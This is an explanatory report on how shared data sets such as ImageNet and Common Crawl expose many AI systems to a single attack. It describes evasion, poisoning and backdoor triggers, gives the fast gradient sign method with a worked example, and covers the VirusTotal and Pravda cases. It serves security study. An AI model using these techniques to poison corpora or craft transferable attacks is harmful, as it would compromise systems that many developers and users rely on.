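# Shared data sets as a single point of attack on AI systems

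## Why a shared data set can expose many systems at once

Developers build most modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems by machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from a large collection of examples instead of following rules written by hand. Such a collection is called a data set, or a corpus when it consists of text. Good data sets are expensive to make, so unrelated developers often use the same ones. A shared data set is one that several separately built systems use for training or testing. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) argued that this sharing is a security risk and emphasized the risk to armed forces. An enemy who steals or corrupts one shared data set may be able to carry out a system-wide attack, a single act that affects every system that depends on that data set.

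### What the data are for, and why developers reuse them

To build a program that recognises stop signs for a self-driving car, developers gather hundreds or thousands of photographs and label each one according to whether it shows a stop sign. A training algorithm then finds what the labelled pictures in this training set have in common, such as large areas of red and the shapes of four letters, and stores these patterns as the model. As Comiter stresses, the model contains no other information about what a sign is, so anything wrong with the pictures carries over into the model.

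Before releasing a model, developers try it on a test set, a collection of labelled examples not used in training. They use the share of correct answers to estimate how well the model will do in use. A benchmark is a test set with a scoring procedure that many developers use to compare their models. It is a held-out test if its makers keep the questions or answers from developers.

Labelling accounts for much of the cost of building a data set. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of ImageNet, the dominant collection of high-resolution photographs. It holds more than 14 million images, which people labelled by hand and sorted into over 20,000 categories. Rather than repeat that work, developers tend to start from ImageNet and add only the pictures their application needs. Makers of language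 models do something similar with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which most open text corpora derive.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by when they happen. An evasion attack comes after training. The attacker alters an input, without changing the model, so that the model gets it wrong. The standard example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it. A human driver still sees a stop sign, but the tape disrupts the patterns on which the model relies. The model mistakes the sign for a green light in Comiter's example, and for a speed limit sign in the case that Vassilev and colleagues mention. With a digital image, the attacker can even change the pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice.

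In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes training data so that models trained on it misbehave. In Comiter's toy example, a face recognition lock should admit Alice and refuse Bob. If someone replaces some of the training pictures of Alice with pictures of Bob, the model learns to identify Bob as Alice and unlocks the door for him.

A cleverer attacker would plant a backdoor, a poisoned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. Lohn describes a demonstration in which anyone wearing a particular pair of eyeglasses, the trigger, could fool the face recognition system. The model passes the developers' ordinary tests because they contain no such glasses. The attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later show it to the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control at both points.

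One practical difficulty of evasion is finding out where to put the tape. An attacker who has a copy of the victim's model can compute this with textbook optimisation methods. Otherwise, the attacker can train a stand-in, called a surrogate model (Comiter's term is "copy model"), search for alterations that fool it, and then try them on the victim. An attack made on one model transfers if it succeeds against another. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the victim model gets wrong. If the victim misreads 60 of 100 altered pictures, the rate is 60 percent.

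Shared data matter to this procedure because a surrogate is useful only if it makes the same mistakes as the victim, and two models that learned from the same pictures should have many weak patterns in common.

### Comiter's argument

Comiter expected data sharing between military branches to become widespread because it saves time and money. Armed forces need images and video of a kind that civilian collections do not contain, and gathering and labelling them is slow and expensive. He could point to a statement from February 2019, when the chief information officer of the US Department of Defense told a congressional subcommittee that the foundation of the department's AI work included "shared data, reusable tools, frameworks, libraries, and standards".

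If many military systems learn from a few data sets, a single breach can expose many of them. Comiter called the shared data set a "single point of vulnerability for system-wide attacks". An enemy who copies one of these data sets can train surrogate models on it and use them to develop altered inputs, which Comiter expected to work against any system trained on the same data. An enemy who manages to change the data set can influence every model later trained on it.

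Stealing a shared data set endangers systems already in service, whereas corrupting it affects only the models that developers later train or retrain on it.

Comiter also thought that the victim might not notice the theft of a data set. Copying a file may not set off an alarm, and an enemy with a working attack has every reason to save it for an extremely important occasion, so the first visible failure could be the most serious. Preparing the data adds to the exposure, because labelling is so laborious that armed forces may give it to many non-experts or to outside firms, all of whom handle material that should be secret.

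Comiter was making a forecast. He relied on a statement of plans for the military side, and he cited a single study from 2016 for the claim that attacks transfer easily from a copy model. One study is thin support for a claim that uses the word "any". He also listed other ways to prepare an evasion attack. The enemy can compile a similar data set independently, as an air force could with radar signatures of its own aircraft, send queries to a publicly available model, or use trial and error. A stolen data set therefore helps an attacker only as far as it improves on these alternatives, and only experiments can measure that improvement.

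Comiter recommended that, by default, organisations not share the data used by critical systems, and that they justify any exception in writing. He also wanted them to keep a map of which systems use which data, so that after a breach administrators would know at once which other systems it had exposed.

### The comparison with software

Computer security has already faced this problem with widely used software. Heartbleed, an accidental flaw in the free encryption software OpenSSL, became public on 7 April 2014. A one-line command was enough to extract private data from an affected server. Only a handful of volunteers maintained OpenSSL, but so many sites used it that at least 44 of the 100 most popular were vulnerable when the news broke. Lohn's *Poison in the Well* opens with this episode because machine learning also depends on shared resources. Its developers use common data sets, pretrained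 models (finished models that others can download and adapt) and code libraries, and they seldom check them.

In Lohn's simplest example of an attack on a data set, a data collector paid by a foreign intelligence agency relabels a picture of a fighter jet as a passenger jet. Lohn concedes that checking the labels might catch this. In a demonstration of a subtler method, researchers made nearly invisible changes to pictures of frogs but left every label correct, and the resulting model mistook aeroplanes for frogs. An attacker also doesn't need access to the original collection. In 2021, many libraries did not verify that a downloaded data set was the one its makers had published. Some that did used MD5, an outdated method that lets an attacker prepare a good file and a bad file with the same digital fingerprint.

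However, all the actual sabotage in Lohn's brief took place in conventional software. For example, one volunteer took over a code library with two million downloads a week and altered it to steal Bitcoin. The cases involving training data are laboratory demonstrations, and Lohn admits it is hard to know exactly how serious the risk is.

The general argument predates both papers. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned against what they called a monoculture, by analogy with a farmer who plants a single crop and loses all of it to one blight. Their target was Microsoft, whose Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. (Their publisher was a trade association that had already warned of the dangers of software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft.) They wrote that worms such as Slammer spread so fast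 because little guesswork was needed about the next machine. Spare machines, they argued, protect against random breakdowns but not against an attack on a flaw that every machine has. Protection against such an attack requires machines of different kinds. Similarly, having ten models doesn't protect against corruption in a data set that all ten were trained on.

Schneier, one of the seven signatories, later had reservations. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that the Storm worm had reached between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. Diversity is also expensive, and an organisation may be safer with one system that experts have secured than with two that nobody on the staff knows well. Schneier also judged two varieties to be hardly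 better than one. The expense of diversity is directly relevant to Comiter's argument, which starts from the fact that separate data sets cost too much.

The analogy is weakest on repair. In Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor* (2014), Geer observed that the fix for Heartbleed was technically trivial, a correction to one line of code, and that the hard part was getting it onto every machine. A trained model has no such line to correct. If its training data were poisoned, the owner has to find the bad examples among what may be millions, remove them and retrain the model, and so does the owner of every other system that used the data. Machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen examples from a finished model, may let them avoid full retraining, but only once they know which examples to remove. Theft of the data is even harder to undo, because there are no bad examples to remove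 and a model retrained on the same data will probably still share weaknesses with the thief's surrogate. Comiter wrote that the owners of compromised systems may have to shut them down, replace them or retrain them, and for a social network's content filter he also suggested more human review of the material.

The analogy may overstate the danger in another respect. Servers with the same version of OpenSSL run identical code, but models trained on the same pictures do not learn identical patterns, because their developers choose different designs, add their own data and start training from different random values. Whether such models still fail together is an empirical question.

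### Do models with shared data fail together?

Systems that share training data often make the same ordinary mistakes, even with no attacker involved. Kleinberg and Raghavan coined the term "algorithmic monoculture" for cases where many decision-makers rely on exactly the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extended the term to systems that only share components, such as training data. On three data sets from fairness research, sharing training data often meant that the systems failed the same individuals and the same racial groups. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) simulated several situations in which models make errors at the same time. They found substantial overlap, particularly where the models shared training sets, algorithms or an underlying large model. These results make Comiter's premise more plausible but do not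 establish it, since an attacker looks for rare inputs that ordinary use might never produce.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the idea to attackers, in the case where AI models of common origin write, defend and test software. An attacker then faces a uniform, predictable target that is open to poisoning during training and to transferable evasion attacks afterwards. Comiter describes the same two attacks for systems that share a data set rather than a model.

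*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows, however, that some training methods can produce *k* models from one data set that fail together about as rarely as if each had its own independent data. The methods must be replicable, meaning that, given two fresh samples from the same source and the same internal random choices, they nearly always produce the same model. When such a method is run *k* times on a single data set, with new random choices each time, the probability that all *k* models get a particular input wrong shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. This requires more data. In the worst case, reducing that probability to a level γ multiplies the required sample size by a factor that grows at least as fast as log(1/γ). The bound for each input also depends on how often a single run gets that input wrong, and an attacker would look for inputs that nearly every run gets wrong.

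### The claims that need evidence

Comiter's case depends on several factual claims. Separately built systems must use the same data in service, not only in official plans. Sharing must also make attacks easier. For that, a surrogate trained on the victim's own data must do clearly better than one trained on similar data, and an amount of poison that an attacker could realistically insert must survive training.

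An attacker might also need no copy of the data set, only knowledge of how it was made. Data sets contain artefacts, which are regularities that come from the way the data set was made and not from the task. If every photograph of one type of vehicle came from the same camera, a model might learn to recognise the camera, and anyone who knew this could exploit it.

The proposed protections, secrecy and diversity, also need testing. Keeping a data set secret helps only if the attacker cannot find a good substitute for it. Diversity can mean mixing many sources into one training set or training different systems on different data sets, and only the second removes the single point of attack that Comiter had in mind.

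## What is shared, and what has gone wrong in deployed systems

Comiter's argument applies only where separately built systems use the same data for training or testing. No public register lists which systems use which data sets, so researchers have had to rely on published papers, corpora documented by their makers, and whatever companies disclose. There is even less evidence that anyone has attacked a shared data set, and it consists of a few case reports.

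### Data sets in published research

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues counted how often machine learning papers use each data set. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue that volunteers and Facebook AI Research compiled. For each of 133 tasks, such as image generation or sentiment analysis, they measured how evenly the papers were spread across the data sets in use.

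Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if papers use every data set equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. If a task has *n* data sets, xᵢ is the number of uses of data set *i*, and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Koch and colleagues multiplied the coefficient by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. For a task with two data sets, one used eight times and the other twice, the corrected coefficient is 0.6.

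By 2020 the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60, close to the 0.63 for income in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with a weaker trend in language tasks. They also traced 43,140 uses of data sets and found that more than half were of data sets introduced by just twelve institutions.

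Researchers also borrow data sets from other tasks. In half of the computer vision communities, at least 71.9 percent of the papers' data sets came from a different task. Only 7.49 percent of image generation papers used data made for image generation. ImageNet, for example, began as a collection for recognising objects, but people now also use it to build image generators, so someone who corrupted it could affect systems with different purposes. Language researchers borrow much less, and in half of their communities the figure was below 27.4 percent.

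In face recognition, where mistakes can have serious consequences, research concentrated on eight data sets. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government fully funded four of them, which accounted for about a third of the uses. This funding connected parties with strong interests of their own to data that the whole field relied on, though it isn't evidence of tampering.

All these figures describe research papers, not products. A researcher may use a famous data set only to compare a new method with older ones, while a company trains its product on something else. The catalogue is also incomplete, although Koch and colleagues judged that the missing papers tended to have little impact. However, they point out that companies use benchmark results to decide which algorithms are suitable for deployment, so a corrupted benchmark could affect products that were never trained on it.

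A small interview study suggests that much commercial machine learning relies on private data. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about security. Nearly all of them worked with data that belonged to their employer or its clients, such as bank customers' records or recordings of conference calls, and one used classified military data. An attacker could not reach many companies at once through such data. However, a developer with private data may still start from a public pretrained model. Also, 21 people recruited through a freelancing website are not a representative sample of the industry.

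### Common Crawl and the open text corpora

The sharing is easier to see in language models, because so many corpora come from Common Crawl, a web archive that a non-profit has published for free since 2008. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at more than 300 billion pages, with three to five billion added each month.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, give Common Crawl's share of three current open corpora. It supplies 97 percent of the documents available in Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI uses for its Olmo models, and all the documents in DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia, the target of earlier poisoning research, supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. The shares of text may differ, because a scientific paper is much longer than a typical web page.

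Corpora built from Common Crawl can be rather different because developers filter it in different ways before training. The crawl contains a great deal of spam, pornography and repeated menu text. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes the usual filtering steps. Developers keep pages in the languages they want and discard those with words from a blocklist. Many then run a classifier that keeps pages resembling a reference collection such as Wikipedia, and they remove duplicates. A poisoned page might therefore survive in one team's corpus but not in another's.

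Most developers in Baack's sample downloaded a filtered version that someone else had published, most often Google's C4 or Pile-CC, from the research group EleutherAI. Everyone who trains on C4 gets the same pages, including any bad ones. Even developers who start from different monthly crawls share much of their data, since about half the addresses in each crawl have appeared in earlier ones.

Developers also face social pressure to use Common Crawl. BigScience, an international project that built an open language model in 2021 and 2022, included it because leaving it out "would constitute too much of a departure" from earlier models and might have invalidated comparisons with them. Keeping models comparable is a respectable scientific reason for relying on the same data, and the Windows monoculture had no such reason.

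*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) gives the most recent exact count of models trained on Common Crawl. Of 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023, at least 30 (64 percent) used a filtered version of it. The true number may be higher, because OpenAI disclosed nothing about the training data for GPT-4, and Meta disclosed nothing about the data for Llama 2. Common Crawl supplied more than 80 percent of the training tokens (words or parts of words) for GPT-3, the model on which OpenAI based the first ChatGPT.

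At the time of Baack's study, Common Crawl had three employees. They left nearly all decisions about content to the people who used the data, and intervened by hand only against spam that might trap the crawler. Similarly, OpenSSL had only a handful of volunteers. Anyone who knew where to look could read the faulty line in OpenSSL, but Common Crawl collects several billion new pages a month, which is too many for anyone to read.

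### What commercial developers disclose

No comparable count exists for newer commercial models. The best material comes from the summaries of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reviewed the summaries available that week. Most providers named Common Crawl but did not say which version they had used, and none listed the websites that its own crawler had visited. By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries and was still looking for those of 46 other models, according to its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

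OpenAI is among the companies that name Common Crawl, the only public data set named in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The company had used the same sentence in its *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and its summary for GPT-5.5. The official template asks providers to list "large" public data sets. According to the Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), these are data sets that exceed 3 percent of the public data used in a modality, such as text or images. So Common Crawl probably made up more than 3 percent of the public text used to train GPT-6 Astra, but its share could have been 5 percent or 90. OpenAI also runs its own crawler and trained the model on licensed, synthetic and user data.

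The archive matters for models that handle pictures too. NVIDIA derived detailed image captions for its Nemotron models from Common Crawl material.

Google disclosed less. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, only describes sectors such as education and law instead of giving the list of large public data sets that the template calls for. According to *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, from the trade site PPC Land, a November 2025 investigation by *The Atlantic* listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that had trained on Common Crawl.

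Disclosure in general appears to be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), an annual ranking, reports that companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data were among the subjects on which they revealed least. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the fall.

Outsiders can't work out how many pages any two commercial models have in common without knowing the version, the share and the filters. If someone found a poisoned page in a Common Crawl release, nobody outside the companies could draw up Comiter's map of exposed systems for the models that most people use. The position for armed forces is no better, since the figures above don't show how many weapons or intelligence systems share a data set.

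### VirusTotal

The best-documented cases of trouble with a shared data source involve malware. VirusTotal, a website Google has owned since 2012, lets anyone upload a suspicious file. Dozens of antivirus programs scan the file, and the site displays their verdicts and shares the samples with the security industry. This gives antivirus makers an inexpensive supply of labelled examples, since a file that several competitors call malicious probably is, but it also lets strangers add files to that supply.

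In 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky showed that a false label could spread from one company's product to others. Its staff made 20 harmless files, marked ten of them as malicious in their own product, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies' products were flagging the marked files. Kaspersky told journalists this proved that competitors copied its work, though it said overcautious detection rules might explain some of the flags.

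Kaspersky had made the files itself, so every alarm was certainly an error. Such certainty is rare in real-world cases, and it makes the evidence that the error spread convincing, even though Kaspersky had a commercial interest in the result. How the error spread is less certain. In 2010 a competitor could simply have copied the verdict into its list of known bad files, without using machine learning. Copying would affect only the ten files, whereas a model that had learned from false labels might also misjudge files that nobody had uploaded.

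In August 2015 Reuters reported that two unnamed former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of trying for years to trick competitors' antivirus products into disabling harmless files on customers' computers. They said staff took a common piece of software, inserted code that made it look infected, and sent the doctored copy anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that other companies' products would then flag the clean original as well. Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign and said it had itself been a victim of doctored files in 2012.

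Microsoft, AVG and Avast had already told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to provoke false alarms in their products. Their accounts are evidence that the attacks happened, but the claim that Kaspersky was behind them rests on two anonymous witnesses.

The US non-profit MITRE lists a later incident, "VirusTotal Poisoning", in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Someone had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. All had the same compilation time, and their code was 74 to 98 percent similar. The researchers concluded that someone had taken one real sample and produced variants of it with metame, a program that rewrites code automatically. Many of the variants would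 not run, but several antivirus makers still classified them as the ransomware.

McAfee observed the uploads and the labels. The ATLAS entry goes further and treats the variants as having poisoned the data used to train models to recognise this family. That is plausible, but the entry does not compare any model before and after the uploads. It also does not establish who sent the files or why, and someone testing metame out of curiosity could have left much the same traces as a saboteur.

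Mink and colleagues mention a VirusTotal case in which attackers poisoned the site's detection system so that it classified benign files as malware. If they mean the same incident, they overstate it. A broken copy of ransomware is not quite a benign file, and the doubtful labels came from the antivirus makers, not from the site's own system.

We can learn little about shared data from the other real attacks on their list. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abuse, but Tay was one company's product learning from its own conversations. Criminals also fooled the face recognition system of the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate its customers, which was an evasion attack on a single firm.

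### The Pravda network

The most prominent recent case involves the Pravda network, a large group of propaganda websites in dozens of languages that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. The French government's agency against foreign digital interference exposed part of the network in February 2024. Few people visit the sites, so some researchers suspected that they were meant for the crawlers that collect text for AI systems. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, named this tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

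NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the idea in March 2025 by questioning ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, and every chatbot did so at least once. Fifty-six answers linked directly to articles on the network's sites. As in its other audits, NewsGuard phrased some questions innocently, loaded others with the false claim, and wrote a third group as a propagandist might, so ordinary users would not see false claims repeated at the same rate.

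Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much less disinformation in a study for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. They asked four chatbots about similar claims. Five percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the information was disputed. The references appeared mostly where reliable sources had published little. The researchers called these gaps data voids and thought they explained the references better than deliberate grooming did. They described their study as small. The two audits also used different questions, chatbots and dates, so the difference between 33 and 5 percent does not measure a change over time.

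Neither audit shows that the network's articles affected the training of a model. Modern chatbots can search the web while composing an answer, so a link to a Pravda article probably means that the chatbot has just retrieved it. If live search explains the result, the developer can fix the problem immediately by blocking the sites. If the claims entered through training, they may persist with search switched off, and the developer may have to retrain the model. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking the same questions with search disabled, or by comparing models trained before and after a particular claim appeared. Without such tests, the case is decent evidence that someone can expose many chatbots to falsehoods at once, but weak evidence that anyone has poisoned a shared training corpus.

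A third route runs through Wikipedia. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, reports that the network's content has reached several language editions of the encyclopaedia. From there, he writes, it "may later be scraped" into training data or turn up through retrieval. His evidence covers only the content's arrival in Wikipedia, and the later steps are conjecture. Removing a link from Wikipedia also doesn't remove it from copies of the page that developers have already downloaded.

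### Confirmed poisonings and unseen ones

To confirm that a shared data set was poisoned, an investigator would have to identify the altered data, show that separately built models had trained on them, and demonstrate that the alteration caused the models' bad behaviour. None of the cases above meets this standard, and neither do the four prominent cases that Hershkovitz selected in April 2026, although he concludes that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". Two of his cases are Tay and the Pravda network, which is the only one of the four that extends into 2025. The other two are researchers' demonstrations, one on Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, the other on a medical model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

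This absence is less reassuring than it may seem, because few people are looking. None of the 21 practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, and almost none had tested a model against an attacker before release. Mink and colleagues accordingly suspect that published reports understate the number of attacks. Since ordinary tests miss a backdoor, even a careful developer could own a poisoned model for years without any reason to investigate. (One partial exception to the general neglect is a search for hijacked domains among the web addresses in image data sets.)

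Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data sets and pretrained models it depends on. Their paper, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2019.

Investigators can also mistake an innocent flaw for an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop weaknesses that resemble planted backdoors simply by learning a bad shortcut. A model may associate cows with grass, for instance, because its training pictures show cows in fields. A failure that follows a particular pattern in the input therefore does not prove sabotage. If ten developers share a data set with an innocent flaw, all ten models could have the same weakness, which might look very much like an attack from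 the outside.

Failed attacks are the hardest to count. An attacker whose doctored files have no effect has no reason to report it, and a company whose filters removed the files may never learn that it stopped an attack. If ten attacks are known to have succeeded, there could have been twelve attempts or ten thousand, and the risk to a developer is very different in the two cases. To estimate how often poisoning attempts work, researchers have to carry out the attack themselves on models whose training data they control.

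## Experiments on fooling a model with a copy of its training data

None of the incidents above involved a stolen data set. The evidence on theft comes from laboratory experiments, in which researchers train both the victim and the surrogate and so control how much data they share. To test Comiter's claim that a stolen data set exposes any system trained on it, researchers have to compare an attacker who has the victim's data with an equally capable attacker who has only other data. Few studies have made that comparison cleanly.

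### How the attack works

The attacker uses the same mathematics as training to find an alteration that fools the surrogate. During training, a program uses a loss function, J, to measure how wrong the model is about a labelled example. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters) would affect J, and adjusts the parameters to reduce J. The attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect J. Moving every pixel in the direction that increases J makes the surrogate more wrong.

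Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, x* the altered one, y the correct label, θ the surrogate's parameters, and ∇ₓJ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so each pixel goes up or down by the same amount, ε.

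Suppose a picture of a stop sign has three pixels with brightness 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The surrogate multiplies them by the weights 2, −3 and 1 and adds the results, and a positive total means "stop sign". The total is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the surrogate is right. To increase the loss, the attacker lowers this total by darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the second. With ε = 0.1, the pixels become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The total is now 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the surrogate gets the picture wrong.

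No single pixel changed the total by more than 0.3, but all three changes moved it in the same direction. A 300 by 300 pixel colour photograph has 270,000 such values, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect.

Whether the victim makes the same mistake depends on its own weights. If those weights are 1.8, −3.2 and 1.1, its total falls from 0.34 to −0.27, so the attack transfers. If they are 2, 1 and −1, the three changes cancel out and the total stays at 1.3. A surrogate trained on the victim's data is more likely to have similar weights.

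Stronger attacks take many small steps, and after each one they limit the total change to any pixel to at most ε from its original value. The standard attack of this type is projected gradient descent.

### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

The best-known explanation of transfer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

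E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E means the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if this agreement survives the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A feature can be useful without being robust. For example, a faint texture might appear in nearly all pictures of cats, but a tiny change in the pixels could remove it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will rely on the texture as readily as on ears or a tail. Two models trained on the same pictures are therefore likely to learn many of the same fragile features, and a change that disturbs those features will fool both models.

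To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary model misclassified it as another class, chosen by a fixed rule, and then labeled it as that class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but have the label "cat" and the fragile features of a cat. To a person, every label in the new data set was wrong. Yet a model trained on it classified 43.7 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a model trained on the original data. Learning from the visible features would have led to wrong answers, so the model must have learned from the fragile ones.

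Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on a mislabelled data set of this kind, made by attacking ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The better a design did on ordinary test pictures after this training, the more often alterations developed on ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained model of that design. The theory predicts this result, although five designs is a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that other weaknesses exist. Nakkiran had deliberately constructed alterations that did not transfer between models, and a model could not learn to classify from them.

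Ilyas and colleagues regard fragile features as properties of the data distribution, the whole population of pictures from which a data set is drawn. If they are right, an attacker who collects a separate sample from the same population should find much the same features, so stealing the victim's sample would add little.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the fragile features behind these attacks depend on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones. If a fragile feature of cat pictures comes from real fur, any large collection of cat pictures will contain it. But the paper also allows for fragile features that respond to artefacts of one data set. To exploit those, an attacker would need the data set or some knowledge of how it was made. Stealing the data set therefore helps an attacker more when a larger share of the model's weaknesses comes from these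 artefacts.

### Other examples from the same source

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that first reported transfer, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained networks on separate parts of a data set, with no examples in common. A "relatively large fraction" of the inputs altered to fool one network also fooled one trained on a different part.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested a year later that neural networks behave much like simple linear models such as the three-pixel example above. Any learning method that works should arrive at similar weights from different samples of the same data. In his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow shows two linear models that were trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s and ended up with similar weights. He adds that attackers who train on their own data depend "somewhat on luck", because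 not every attack transfers.

This also happens with data other than pictures. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, studied programs that recognise walking, sitting and other activities from motion sensors. They divided the participants in each of three data sets into two groups and trained one network on each. Alterations developed on one network often fooled the other. Transfer was weaker for the data set that volunteers recorded during their daily routine, which had noisier readings.

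However, any wrong answer counted as a success for these alterations. When Sah and Ghasemzadeh tried to make the second network give one particular wrong answer, such as "sitting", the attack failed on all three data sets. This limitation matters to an enemy who wants a tank classified as a school bus, though it may not matter to vandals who would accept any mistake.

These results weaken the case for stealing a training set. They also weaken the case for training each of an organisation's systems on a different part of the data as a simple precaution, because someone who obtains one part can probably still attack the systems trained on the others.

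### A perfect copy is no guarantee

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) gave the surrogate and 100 victims the same training data, learning algorithm and architecture. The models differed only in the random values from which training started. The researchers picked 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits, developed 100 alterations of each on the surrogate, and tried all of them on every victim. On average, only 8 percent of the attempts succeeded. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10, the figure was 36 percent.

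These figures probably understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The method looked for alterations very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, the point at which its answer changes. A victim model whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify such a picture correctly, but a real attacker would usually alter the picture enough to move it well past the boundary. Even so, the results contradict Comiter's claim.

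The results were also hard to predict. Katzir and Elovici trained a second surrogate that differed from the first only in its random start. Among the alterations that had fooled at least one victim, the two surrogates led to the same outcome in only 27 percent of cases. The victim's type also mattered in unexpected ways. The altered digits fooled random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, in 74 percent of attempts, even though the surrogate was a neural network.

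Katzir and Elovici argue from this that transfer is of little use to anyone who can't risk failing. Their example is a wanted person who has to get past an airport's face recognition system. A disguise that works 80 percent of the time leaves a one in five chance of arrest. The argument applies well to Comiter's patient enemy, who can't test the attack beforehand without giving it away, but poorly to a spammer, who can send a million altered messages and profit if 8 percent get through.

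The argument also doesn't cover attackers who can choose which picture to alter. Success varied far more between pictures than between alterations of the same picture, and for a very small number of digits the average success rate was 80 percent or more. An attacker with a copy of the data could train 100 practice models to find such pictures and use only those. This doesn't help the person at the airport, who can use only their own face, but it might help an army that can choose which of its vehicles to disguise.

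*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that many attacks on machine learning are either too unlikely to justify the cost of hardening the model or better countered by protections outside it.

### Varying the overlap

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested shared data most directly, in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*. They trained the surrogate and the victim on sets of equal size that shared 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of their data. To keep the size constant, they gave each model only half of the original data.

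Richards and colleagues also varied how many classes the two models had in common, because an attacker who cannot see the victim's labels may guess them wrongly. Antivirus products, for example, differ widely in how they divide malware into families. The researchers measured an attack's success as the fall in the victim's accuracy when they altered the test pictures, and averaged five runs for each combination. The table gives the correlation between success and each kind of overlap.

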